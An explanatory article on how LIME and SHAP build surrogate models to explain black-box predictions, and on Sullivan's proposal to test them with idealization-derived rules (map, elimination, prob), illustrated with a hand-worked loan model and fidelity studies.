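# Testing whether LIME and SHAP explanations match the models they explain: idealization rules as experimental tests

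## What LIME, SHAP and idealization are

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, either method can return a short list of facts about the application, such as income or existing debt, with a number for how far each one pushed the prediction up or down. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) appeared in 2016 and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. Both belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to show people why complex models produce their outputs. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, ranks their family of methods as the most influential in the field.

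LIME and SHAP each build a second, far simpler model and take the explanation from that, rather than displaying the inner workings of the original. The simple model is false in places because a handful of numbers cannot reproduce a large neural network. Some critics think this is reason enough to abandon the approach. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that such explanations must be wrong, and that nobody should use models that need them for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan, a philosopher of science, replied that physicists and economists rely on models they know to be false, often successfully. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealization and have theories about when one is acceptable. Sullivan proposed turning those theories into tests for LIME and SHAP.

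### The basic terms

The *black box*, written b, is the model that someone wants to explain. It is called a black box because the explanation method uses only its inputs and outputs, so the term can apply to a forest of a thousand decision trees or a one-line formula. Its output may be a probability or a yes or no, which the examples below write as 1 and 0. A *feature* is one item of the input, such as an applicant's income, a word in an email or a patch of a photograph. A *perturbation* is an altered copy of an input, which a method makes to see how the black box's output changes. The *surrogate*, written e, is the simpler model that the method builds to stand in for the black box.

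The features in an explanation can differ from the ones the black box uses. A text classifier may turn words into long lists of numbers that people can't interpret, while the explanation uses only the presence or absence of words. LIME and SHAP both handle this with a binary vector z that has one entry per feature. A 1 keeps the feature as it was in the original input, and a 0 removes it. A surrogate that takes z as input is usually written g(z).

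Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so "removing" a feature means replacing it with something else, such as a grey patch in a photograph or another person's income in a loan application. This limits what an explanation can express. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", an explanation based on which patches are present or absent cannot show that the sepia tone led to the label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

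### How LIME builds its surrogate

The sepia case comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME. LIME explains the output on one input x as follows.

1. Make many copies of x, each with a random selection of features switched off. The number of features switched off is random too, so some copies stay close to x and others end up far away.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record the output.
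3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from x.
4. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, with errors on heavily weighted copies counting for more, and allow it at most K features.

The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(b, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · [b(z) − g(z)]²

Here b(z) is short for the black box's output on the copy that the switches z describe. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. In the paper, the complexity penalty Ω is zero for models with up to K features and infinite for larger ones. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits a model to the selected features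 by least squares.

Using LIME with 5,000 perturbations, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a thousand-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, though explaining one from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. LIME can also reveal problems with an accurate classifier. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on posts held back from training. LIME's explanation of one of its predictions gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers that have no bearing on religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

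Ribeiro and colleagues wanted the surrogate to have *local fidelity*. Fidelity is measured agreement between the surrogate and the black box on a stated set of inputs, and it is local when those inputs are near x. They did not promise local fidelity in every case. If the black box bends sharply near x, there may be no short linear model that fits it, so they suggested measuring the fit on the perturbations and showing the user the result.

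What counts as "near" depends on a width setting. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that LIME's software uses a default width of 0.25 for images, 25 for text, and a value that grows with the number of features for tables. The same paper shows that with a narrow enough width, only copies with a single feature missing still count, so LIME reduces to removing features one at a time. The penalty also varies. The software uses ridge regression by default, which shrinks all coefficients a little, while *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), the first theoretical analysis of LIME, drops the penalty to make the mathematics tractable.

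LIME provably behaves sensibly in some ways. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) derives an explicit formula for the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of perturbations grows. If the black box is linear, the explanation is linear in the same way, and a feature that the black box never uses gets no credit. The paper also finds artifacts when the black box outputs 1 inside some region and 0 outside it (an indicator function), as a model that only approves or refuses does.

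### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP starts from a problem in cooperative game theory. Several players earn a sum together, and each would have earned something different alone or in a smaller group. How should they split the money? Lloyd Shapley's answer, from 1953, was to pay each player the average of what they add when they join. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives the most intuitive version: line the players up in random order, let them enter one at a time, note how much the total rises when player i walks in, and average over all the orders. As a formula, with M players,

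φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i. |S| is the size of the group, v(S) is what the group earns, and the fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the features the players and the prediction the money. Their surrogate is a plain sum:

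g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

The first term, φ₀, is the base value, the prediction when nothing is known about the case. Every other term is one feature's share. With all the switches on, the base value and the shares add up to the black box's output for x. Lundberg and Lee called this property *local accuracy* and paired it with two others. The first is that a missing feature gets no credit. The second, *consistency*, is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's credit never falls. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) points out that the Saabas method, an earlier way of explaining tree models, has local accuracy but not consistency. Lundberg and Lee showed that for a given v, exactly one additive surrogate has all three properties, and its coefficients are the Shapley values.

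The function v has to give the model's output "when only the features in S are known", but the black box accepts only complete inputs. The values for the unknown features therefore come from *background data*, a set of other cases. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three main ways to supply them. The first takes the values from a single reference case. The second takes them from every background case in turn and averages the outputs, which gives marginal Shapley values. The third averages only over cases that share the known values, which gives conditional Shapley values. The marginal and conditional versions agree only if the features are statistically independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version, then assumed independence to make it computable, which in effect replaces it with the marginal version.

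Every option has awkward results. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows them on linear models, where the arithmetic is easy to follow. An all-zeros reference can produce strange credits because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. If the reference is an average person, someone of average height gets no credit for height, however the model uses it. Conditional values can give a feature the model never uses as much credit as a correlated feature it does use. Sarpong and Commey conclude that an attribution has meaning only relative to such choices, and they want authors to report the reference or background along with the numbers.

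SHAP is closer to LIME than its origins suggest. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's own regression yields Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces the closeness weights with

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|) ]

where |z| is the number of switches on and C(M, |z|) counts the ways of choosing that many features out of M. The weight is infinite for the copy with everything on and for the copy with everything off, so the surrogate has to pass exactly through both points. LIME's usual weights are finite everywhere. It therefore has no guarantee of local accuracy, and its surrogate can miss the very prediction it is there to explain.

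### A loan model worked by hand

Suppose a black-box model decides loan applications using two features, each either 0 or 1. Feature 1 is 1 if the applicant's income is high, and feature 2 is 1 if the applicant's debt is low. Of the four possible applicants, the model approves (outputs 1 for) only (1,1), who has high income and low debt.

SHAP can explain that approval using (0,0), low income and high debt, as the single reference. Switching a feature off then means setting it to 0. With both features off, the output is 0, so φ₀ = 0. The features can be switched back on in either order. If income comes first, it adds 0 because the applicant still has high debt, and debt then adds 1. If debt comes first, it adds 0 and income then adds 1. Each feature's average contribution is therefore ½, and the surrogate is ½z₁ + ½z₂.

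This LIME-style fit uses all four copies, weights them equally and leaves out the penalty. Copies with high income have outputs 0 and 1, which average ½, while copies with low income average 0. The income coefficient is the difference, ½, and by symmetry the debt coefficient is also ½. The four outputs average ¼ and each feature's term averages ¼, so the intercept is ¼ − ¼ − ¼ = −¼. The surrogate is −¼ + ½z₁ + ½z₂.

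Real LIME gives closer copies more weight. If each changed feature halves a copy's weight, the copies have weights 1, ½, ½ and ¼, and the best fit becomes −4/9 + ⅔z₁ + ⅔z₂.

| Income high | Debt low | Black box | SHAP | LIME-style, equal weights | LIME-style, weight halves per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −¼ | −4/9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ¼ | 2/9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ¼ | 2/9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¾ | 8/9 |

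SHAP's surrogate is exact for the applicant being explained and for the reference, as its infinite weights require, and off by a half on the other two. The equal-weight fit is off by a quarter on all four, including the applicant being explained. Giving more weight to close copies reduces the error on that applicant to a ninth but raises the error on the farthest copy to four ninths. As the width narrows further, the fit approaches −1 + z₁ + z₂, which is exact for (1,1) and its two neighbours but outputs −1 for the remaining applicant, whom the black box scores 0. If only decisions matter and outputs are rounded at ½, both LIME-style fits in the table match the black box on all four applicants, while SHAP's surrogate outputs exactly ½ for two of them.

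The choice of background changes the explanation even in a model this small. If we replace the single reference with all four applicants, equally common, and use marginal values, the base value rises to ¼, the approval rate, and each feature's share drops to ⅜. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that marginal values are the average of the values obtained from each background case separately. Income's share is ½ against (0,0), 1 against (0,1), and 0 against the two cases that already have high income, which averages to ⅜. The shares still add up to the prediction, ¼ + ⅜ + ⅜ = 1. But turning income's switch off used to mean setting income to low, and now means drawing it from the pool, so intermediate settings of the surrogate no longer describe any particular applicant.

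Each surrogate is also specific to one input. For the applicant with high income and high debt, judged against (0,0), the model refuses every copy, so SHAP assigns zero to both features. That surrogate outputs 0 for every setting of the switches, and it would be badly wrong about applicant (1,1).

### Idealization and the ideal gas law

In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Weisberg (2007) defines idealization as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, which relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its temperature T and number of particles N (k is a constant). Sullivan and a co-author went through a textbook derivation that shows where the falsehood enters.

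Statistical mechanics describes a gas by a sum over all the states it could be in, Z = Σ e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of a state. If we assume that the particles exert no forces on one another, which is false of every real gas, the room available to each particle is proportional to the volume V, so Z for N particles is proportional to V^N. The pressure is P = kT · d(ln Z)/dV, which then gives PV = NkT.

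Without the false assumption the same theory gives a longer equation:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

B corrects for forces between pairs of particles, C for triplets, and so on. In a hot, thin gas, V is large, so the corrections nearly vanish and the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. Under high pressure, the corrections are too large to ignore, so the ideal gas law fails and physicists use other equations, such as the van der Waals equation. The idealization therefore has a known range, and the more accurate equation shows why it works within that range.

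*Depth* (Strevens 2011) summarises the philosopher Michael Strevens's account of explanation, on which a good explanation includes only the *difference-makers*, the causes that made a difference to whether something happened. When a brick breaks a window, its exact speed affects how the glass flies, but a slightly slower brick would have broken the window too. The difference-makers are what remains after removing as much detail as possible from the causal story while it still implies the event or makes it highly probable. A model may distort whatever can be removed. For example, collisions between molecules affect a gas, but they make no difference to whether its pressure and volume vary inversely, so a model may leave them out. Sullivan calls the practice of keeping the difference-makers and distorting only the rest *minimalist idealization*.

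Strevens argues in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization* that it is better to state falsely that there are no collisions than to leave them out, because setting a quantity to zero, against plain fact, is a forceful way to communicate that it is irrelevant. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, the source of the derivation above, reply that the longer equation reveals the same irrelevance with more work, so the falsehood adds convenience but no understanding. This disagreement does not change the condition for a good idealization. Sullivan and Khalifa themselves observe that if the corrections had not dropped out of the accurate equation, the idealized model would have wrongly marked the forces as irrelevant.

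Sullivan's example of that kind of failure is a nitrogen pollution model that the Dutch national health institute, RIVM, had in 2021. To save computation, the model cut off the spread of nitrogen from roads at five kilometres, but it let nitrogen from farms travel much farther. It overestimated farms' share of the pollution, and RIVM later removed the shortcut. The gas law and the nitrogen model both simplify by assuming something false, but the nitrogen model distorted something that made a difference to the answer people wanted.

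Minimalism has rival accounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss distortions that nobody can remove from a model without dismantling it, which leaves no accurate version to compare with the idealized one. Sullivan adopts minimalism as a working hypothesis, reasoning that explainable AI similarly aims to pick out, from many details, the features that decided the case.

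### Idealizing the world and idealizing a model

The gas law simplifies gases, whereas a LIME or SHAP surrogate simplifies another model. Sullivan distinguishes the Model-World question, which is how a black box idealizes the world, from the Model-Model question, which is how an explanation idealizes the black box. For the loan model, the Model-World question is whether high income and low debt really are what matters for repayment. LIME and SHAP have to be judged on the Model-Model question. A surrogate could copy the loan model perfectly even if the loan model was very bad at predicting who repays.

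The Model-Model question has the practical advantage that anyone can feed the same application to a black box and its surrogate and compare the outputs. This kind of side-by-side test isn't possible with a real gas and an idealized one that has no molecular forces.

In the loan example, both features are difference-makers for applicant (1,1)'s approval, since changing either one leads to a refusal. SHAP and the LIME-style fits all correctly credit both features, and do so equally. Their outputs still differ from the black box's, because a sum of separate contributions cannot express an *interaction*, an effect of one feature that depends on the value of another. Here, income has no effect unless debt is low. Whether that distortion resembles the missing collisions or the five-kilometre cut-off depends on what the surrogate has to get right, and Sullivan's three rules (map, elimination and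 prob) each set a different requirement.

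## How a philosophy of idealization yields three testable rules

On Sullivan's account, a distortion is acceptable if it serves the model's purpose and meets the norms of a well-founded practice of idealization. The ideal gas law and the Dutch nitrogen model both contain a falsehood, so that can't explain why one is acceptable and the other isn't.

A surrogate's errors therefore don't condemn LIME or SHAP by themselves, but they aren't automatically harmless. Other philosophers had already argued that such methods are minimalist idealizations, since they simplify and point to difference-makers. Sullivan objects that this describes the methods' aim, and that only a test can show whether they achieve it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) uses the point about falsehood to make a more modest claim, that people can gain some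 understanding of a model from explanations that aren't strictly true. Understanding here means a grasp of connections, which someone can have to a degree without an actual explanation. Sullivan's standard is higher, because minimalism requires the explanation to get the difference-makers right.

Sullivan's framework, SIDEs (from "Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'"), has five phases:

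- *Purpose:* what the explanation is for. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME to help people decide whether to trust a model. But a patient can trust a doctor without following the diagnosis, while other people withhold trust until they understand the reasoning, and these two kinds of trust call for different explanations.
- *Idealization practice:* the methods of simplifying, and what justifies them. Sullivan's working hypothesis here is minimalism.
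- *Ideals:* the values behind the practice. For minimalism, these are simplicity and isolating the difference-makers.
- *Rules:* tests that turn those values into something a researcher can check.
- *User-facing explanations:* what the reader of the explanation sees. Physicists generally know where the ideal gas law breaks down, but few loan applicants know where a surrogate does.

An idealization succeeds if it meets the standard at every phase and the phases fit together. Suppose a model rejects an applicant mainly because of gender, and the applicant wants advice on how to get approved next time. Advice that leaves out gender may serve that purpose well, but it would be deceptive as an explanation of the rejection.

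Sullivan identifies ideals and rules as the phase, of the five, most in need of new work. It is also the phase where philosophical ideas become tests that a computer scientist can run.

### From Strevens's entailment test to map, elimination and prob

Sullivan derived the rules from Strevens's procedure for finding difference-makers, which removes detail from a causal story for as long as the story still implies the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a more formal version, in which the story is a set of statements that together entail the event. The derivation must run from cause to effect.

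The loan model approves applicants with high income and low debt and rejects all others. A starting list for one approval might contain that rule and the applicant's high income, low debt and first name. Approval still follows from the list without the first name, so the name is removed. The low debt is kept because approval would not follow without it.

For LIME and SHAP, the corresponding condition is that the surrogate gives the same result as the black box, even though it omits or distorts most of the black box's workings. Researchers can make this condition precise in several ways. Strevens understands making a difference in causal terms, but Sullivan notes that minimalism is also compatible with logical, mathematical or probabilistic notions of it. The three rules illustrate how a researcher might proceed, and Sullivan leaves room for others.

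The *map* rule compares outputs:

for every input x, b(x) = e(x)

The name refers to the mapping from inputs to outputs. A single disagreement breaks the rule, so agreement on a sample of inputs can't establish it. The loan model has only four possible inputs, so anyone can check them all, but a model with 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion.

Checking map does not examine which features the explanation picks out, and Sullivan considers this its main drawback. People usually want the reasons for a decision, and a surrogate might reach the same outputs from different features. But if b and e agree on every combination of feature values, changing a feature changes one output exactly when it changes the other, so both must depend on the same features. The drawback appears when testers check fewer combinations, as they nearly always must. Suppose that in a bank's records everyone with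 a high income lives in one district, and nobody else does. A surrogate that uses district will match, on every record, a black box that uses income, but it will fail on the first applicant who breaks the pattern.

Map is also stricter than the theory it comes from. For Strevens, the best explanation balances accuracy, generality and cohesion (roughly, whether the explanation covers one kind of process or several unrelated ones), so a less accurate explanation can be better if it is general enough. Map doesn't allow this tradeoff, because it requires equality for every x. But it does give a definite answer, whereas Strevens doesn't say how to measure the three qualities or weigh them against each other, which reviewers of his book complained about. Map best suits someone who wants to use the surrogate as a stand-in, for example to predict what the black box will do with new applications.

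The *elimination* rule is closer to Strevens's own procedure:

for every Y ⊂ Iₑ, b(X − Y) = b(X)

X is the full set of features in one case, Iₑ is the set of features that the explanation marks as irrelevant, and Y is any selection from Iₑ. The rule is that the black box should make the same decision if we remove any combination of the supposedly irrelevant features. The surrogate supplies only the list of irrelevant features, and all the outputs in the test come from the black box, so the surrogate's numbers could be badly off without breaking the rule.

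Testing combinations matters because one feature can be enough to preserve a prediction when another is removed. For example, a second lender's model might approve anyone with either a high income or low debt. An applicant with both would still be approved after losing either one. If an explanation labeled both features irrelevant, removing them one at a time would not reveal the mistake, but removing them together would. When every combination is checked, each additional feature labeled irrelevant roughly doubles the number of tests, so ten such features require 1,023 tests.

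Elimination doesn't check whether the features an explanation keeps are relevant. An explanation that treats every feature as relevant passes automatically, even if most of the features had no effect, because it leaves nothing out to test. Strevens's procedure avoids this by continuing until nothing more can be removed. Sullivan's formula checks only that whatever the explanation left out was safe to leave out.

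Elimination applies to one decision at a time, so it suits an applicant who asks about their own case. Sullivan points out that this makes success easier, since some decisions can pass while others fail, but it also means someone has to test each decision separately.

The *prob* rule relaxes either of the other two:

for every x, P(rule(x)) > t

Here "rule" is map or elimination, and t is a threshold. Prob(map), for instance, requires the surrogate and the black box to agree with probability above t. Sullivan thinks prob could be appropriate for debugging a model or removing bias from it. A rejected applicant has more reason to object, because they may want the actual reason for the decision, which could differ from the most probable one.

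Strevens holds that a probabilistic explanation is often better than a deterministic one, in some cases even when a deterministic process produced the event. This doesn't support prob, because Strevens is concerned with how likely the event was given the factors in the explanation, while prob in Sullivan's formula is the probability that the explanation matches the model. Explaining why an approval was 90% likely, for example, doesn't give the explanation a 90% chance of being correct.

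The formula also doesn't specify where the probability comes from. For a fixed input and surrogate, b(x) and e(x) either agree or they don't. The randomness can come from choosing inputs at random, or from LIME's random perturbations, which can produce a different surrogate on each run. Anyone estimating prob has to specify which of these they use.

### Sullivan's verdict on LIME and SHAP

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fail map because their measured agreement with black boxes is imperfect. In the comparison Sullivan cites, the best method approached 85% agreement, and LIME often scored lower. LIME and SHAP have some success with prob(map), depending on the threshold. But if the ideal is causal entailment, Sullivan thinks even a threshold of 0.8 may be too low, in which case both methods fail as minimalist idealizations.

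Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination, so relied on indirect evidence. In 2020, researchers hid the feature that mattered most to a classifier from both LIME and SHAP. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the methods don't reliably satisfy elimination. The rigged classifiers could still score well on prob(map), so one rule can be met without the other, and Sullivan suggests that a minimalist idealization may have to satisfy both.

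Sullivan ran no new experiments, so the verdict is qualitative. The attacks show that someone can build a model that defeats LIME and SHAP, but not how often the methods fail on models that weren't built to fool them. Sullivan also doesn't conclude that people should abandon the two methods, which might still succeed under a less demanding practice, such as combining several imperfect models.

The verdict on the map rule has a different problem, because the rule is written for a single e that covers every input, and neither LIME nor SHAP produces one.

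### Three readings of e(x)

LIME and SHAP build a new surrogate for each input they explain. If eₓ is the surrogate for input x, then "b(x) = e(x) for every x" could mean any of the following:

| Reading | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Pointwise | for every x, b(x) = eₓ(x) |
| Neighbourhood | for every x and every x′ near x, b(x′) = eₓ(x′) |
| Global | for every x and every x′, b(x′) = eₓ(x′) |

The pointwise reading requires each surrogate to reproduce only the one prediction it explains. Exact SHAP passes by construction, because this requirement is its local accuracy property. Only some approximations of SHAP preserve the guarantee. Kernel SHAP, the regression method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, can build the match into its equations before solving them. An older sampling method estimates each feature's share separately, so sampling error can keep the total from matching the prediction.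 LIME can fail the test, as the equal-weight fit to the loan model does.

The pointwise test is easy to pass. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, observe that if an explanation only has to hold at x itself, a method can score perfectly by returning a constant equal to b(x). Such an explanation is worthless because it adds nothing to the prediction. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, call agreement at x alone *point-fidelity*. They report it in their experiments but repeat an earlier warning that it can mislead because it doesn't measure how well the explanation carries over to nearby inputs.

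The neighbourhood reading is closest to what both methods were meant to achieve. It corresponds to the local fidelity that Ribeiro and colleagues wanted from LIME, and Lundberg and Lee wrote that the goal of local methods is to match the black box on copies close to the original.

For models that output numbers, Plumb and colleagues define neighbourhood-fidelity as the average squared gap between the two models:

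F = E[ (eₓ(x′) − b(x′))² ], with x′ drawn from Nₓ

Nₓ is a probability distribution over inputs around x, and lower values of F are better. If Nₓ puts all its weight on x, the formula reduces to point-fidelity.

For yes-or-no models, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a local explanation as a region Rₓ containing x, paired with a simple classifier that applies inside it. The error is the share of inputs in Rₓ on which the classifier and the black box disagree. The prob(map) formula then literally means that, for every x, the two models agree on more than a share t of the inputs in Rₓ.

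LIME roughly fits this definition. It has a linear surrogate and an implied region, although the region has no edge because LIME's weights fade with distance without reaching zero. SHAP doesn't fit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say it is unclear which region a SHAP explanation covers and which classifier it uses. Anyone running the neighbourhood test on SHAP therefore has to add a cut-off that turns SHAP's sum into a decision, a way to translate a new input x′ into on/off switches, and a definition of "near".

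SHAP's own weights can't supply that definition because they don't fall steadily as more features change, as weights describing a neighbourhood of x would. Lundberg and Lee show that the weights are symmetric, so a copy that has lost three of the applicant's four features counts as much as one that has lost a single feature. The formula gives each of those copies a weight of ¼, and gives ⅛ to a copy that keeps two features.

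On the global reading, each surrogate has to match the black box everywhere, so a linear surrogate can pass only if the black box is linear too. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that such a match would defeat the purpose of explaining, because people could use the surrogate instead of the black box. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded in the original LIME paper that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model.

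Even when the black box is linear, a SHAP explanation of one case doesn't always show how the model treats others. If an applicant's income equals the average used as the reference, SHAP gives income a value of zero, so that applicant's surrogate doesn't show how the model treats people with other incomes.

If the rule requires exact agreement, a surrogate that passes the global test also passes the neighbourhood test, and one that passes the neighbourhood test also passes the pointwise test. This may not hold if the rule uses average error. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, picked 50 points where it gave both classes almost equal probability, and fitted a logistic surrogate around each. The average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.109 close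 to the chosen points but only 0.054 across the whole neighbourhood. The neighbourhood average can be low despite a poor fit near the centre if few of the test inputs fall there. Burger chose points on the boundary between the two classes, so the two averages may be closer for typical inputs.

Sullivan presents map as a global rule. Read that way, LIME and SHAP are bound to fail for almost any model complex enough to need explaining, and we learn little from the failure about the quality of a particular explanation. Under the pointwise reading, exact SHAP passes no matter how poorly its surrogate fits away from the point being explained. The neighbourhood reading is the only one whose result depends on how well the surrogate fits, but the result also depends on the choice of region.

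### Comparing scores or labels

The map rule also leaves open what kind of output the two models have to share. A *score* is a number, such as a probability of 0.7, and a *label* is a decision, such as "approve". A cut-off, often ½, converts scores to labels. Two models with the same score therefore have the same label, but two models with the same label can have different scores. In Burger's example, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become label 1. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly the same but lead to opposite decisions.

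A fitted surrogate rarely matches the black box's score exactly, so researchers who compare scores usually report an average gap. Burger interprets the squared gap using the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts that equals the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Suppose the black box's probability f were the true chance of an event. A forecaster who used the surrogate's probability g instead would, on average, receive a penalty exactly (g − f)² higher than the black box's.

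This interpretation requires g to be a probability, and the output of a linear surrogate often isn't one. In the loan example, the equal-weight LIME fit outputs −¼ for one applicant.

When there are more than two classes, LIME explains each class separately, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, so a single surrogate gives the score for only one class. To find out which label LIME implies for a photograph, a tester would have to build a surrogate for every class and compare their outputs.

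Which comparison is better depends on the use. If a bank sets interest rates by the model's probability, an error in that probability matters even when the label is right. An applicant who only wants to know whether the loan is approved can ignore such errors. Elimination, as Sullivan states it, concerns the decision.

### The three rules on the loan model

The loan model is small enough to check every reading in full. The explained applicant is (1,1), with high income and low debt. The reference for SHAP is (0,0), so the switches z₁ and z₂ are the applicant's two features. SHAP's surrogate is ½z₁ + ½z₂, and the equal-weight LIME-style surrogate is −¼ + ½z₁ + ½z₂. A surrogate score of ½ or above counts as approval. The "neighbours" of (1,1) are the two applicants who differ from it in one feature.

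| Applicants compared | SHAP, matching scores | LIME-style, matching scores | SHAP, matching labels | LIME-style, matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) only | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| (1,1) and its neighbours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All four | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The LIME-style surrogate always matches the model's label but never its score, so it passes map on every reading if the test compares labels and fails on every reading if the test compares scores. SHAP passes only the pointwise test, whether the test compares labels or scores. With four equally common applicants and a threshold of 0.8, the LIME-style surrogate satisfies prob(map) for labels, and neither surrogate satisfies it for scores.

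SHAP does poorly on labels because its scores for the two neighbours are exactly ½, which counts as approval here. If approval required a score above ½, SHAP would match all four labels too.

Counting exact score matches also ranks SHAP and the LIME-style fit differently from measuring the average squared gap. SHAP matches two scores and the LIME-style fit matches none, but SHAP's two errors are larger, so its average squared gap is ⅛, compared with 1/16 for the LIME-style fit. No other linear surrogate could have a smaller average squared gap than the LIME-style fit, because the fit was chosen to minimise it.

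Both surrogates satisfy elimination, but trivially. Each gives both features a weight of ½, so neither treats any feature as irrelevant and there is nothing to remove. Both features do matter here, since removing either would turn the approval into a refusal, but satisfying elimination does not establish this. The second lender's model approves anyone with high income or low debt, and for the same applicant and reference, SHAP also gives ½z₁ + ½z₂. That explanation again satisfies both elimination and the pointwise version of map, although this applicant could lose either feature and still get the loan. If satisfying both rules is meant to exclude such cases, as Sullivan seems to intend, map has to cover more than the explained point.

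SHAP assigns zero to both features of the refused applicant (1,0), who has high income and high debt, marking them as irrelevant. Under the elimination rule, removing either or both should therefore leave the refusal in place. It does when the tester replaces them with the values from (0,0). But if the tester removes the debt feature by substituting a low-debt value, the model approves the applicant, and the same explanation breaks the rule. Strevens's procedure doesn't require choosing a replacement value, because deleting a statement from a derivation leaves open whether that statement is true, whereas a black box needs a value for every feature.

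## Counting matching predictions across a dataset

Few models are small enough to check on every possible input, as the loan model is, so testers usually settle for a dataset. They give every case to both the black box and the surrogate, write down the two labels, and report how often these match:

agreement = (number of cases where b(x) = e(x)) / (number of cases)

*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) applies this formula to a surrogate decision tree three levels deep. Papers that count matching labels usually call the result fidelity. A match doesn't require the black box to be right. If the black box labels a healthy patient as depressed, the case counts as a match only if the surrogate does too.

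An agreement rate estimates the probability in prob(map), provided that future cases resemble the dataset. For when they don't, *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) gives a second definition that weights each case by its probability under a chosen distribution. Suppose a tenth of a bank's past applicants were self-employed, but a third of its new ones are. A surrogate that matches the model less often for self-employed applicants than for others will have a higher agreement rate on the old records than on the new applicants.

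Counting matches is simple when one surrogate covers the whole model, as the decision tree does. LIME builds a new surrogate for every case, so the tester has to decide which surrogate labels which case. One option is to test each surrogate only on the case it was built for, which is the pointwise reading of the map rule. Another is to label the whole dataset with a limited number of surrogates, which requires a way to assign cases to them. Studies have made different choices, so the same score, such as 85%, may mean different things in different studies.

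### The experiment behind the 85% figure

Sullivan attributes the 85% figure to a comparison of several explanation methods in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (2019). Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues ran that comparison to test their own method, MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), and did not test SHAP.

MUSE describes a whole black box with one set of if-then rules. The outer part of each rule picks out a group, such as patients who smoke and don't exercise, and the inner part labels some people in that group. An algorithm searches for a short rule set that usually matches the black box's predictions, covers most cases, and rarely applies two rules to the same case.

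Lakkaraju and colleagues used the health records of 33,458 people from an online portal. The model being explained was a five-layer neural network that labelled each person depressed or healthy. They plotted agreement against the size of the explanation, measured by the number of rules and the average number of conditions per rule ("age is at least 50" is one condition). They compared their method with a modified LIME and two older rule-learning methods trained on the network's labels.

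LIME needed modifying because its linear models have no rules to count. The variant, LIME-DS, replaces each linear model with a small set of if-then rules (a "decision set"). This made the sizes comparable, but the results for LIME-DS don't show how well LIME's usual linear surrogates match a black box.

The paper also doesn't explain how LIME-DS chose a local rule set for each record. Its authors knew about the general difficulty, and left LIME out of a separate comparison because it doesn't specify which local model applies where. They had also planned to ask people questions about how the network treats particular groups of patients, but the first few test subjects found these almost impossible to answer from LIME's explanations.

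MUSE matched the network's predictions on about 80% of records with an average of 10 conditions per rule. The other methods, including LIME-DS, needed at least 20 conditions per rule to do as well.

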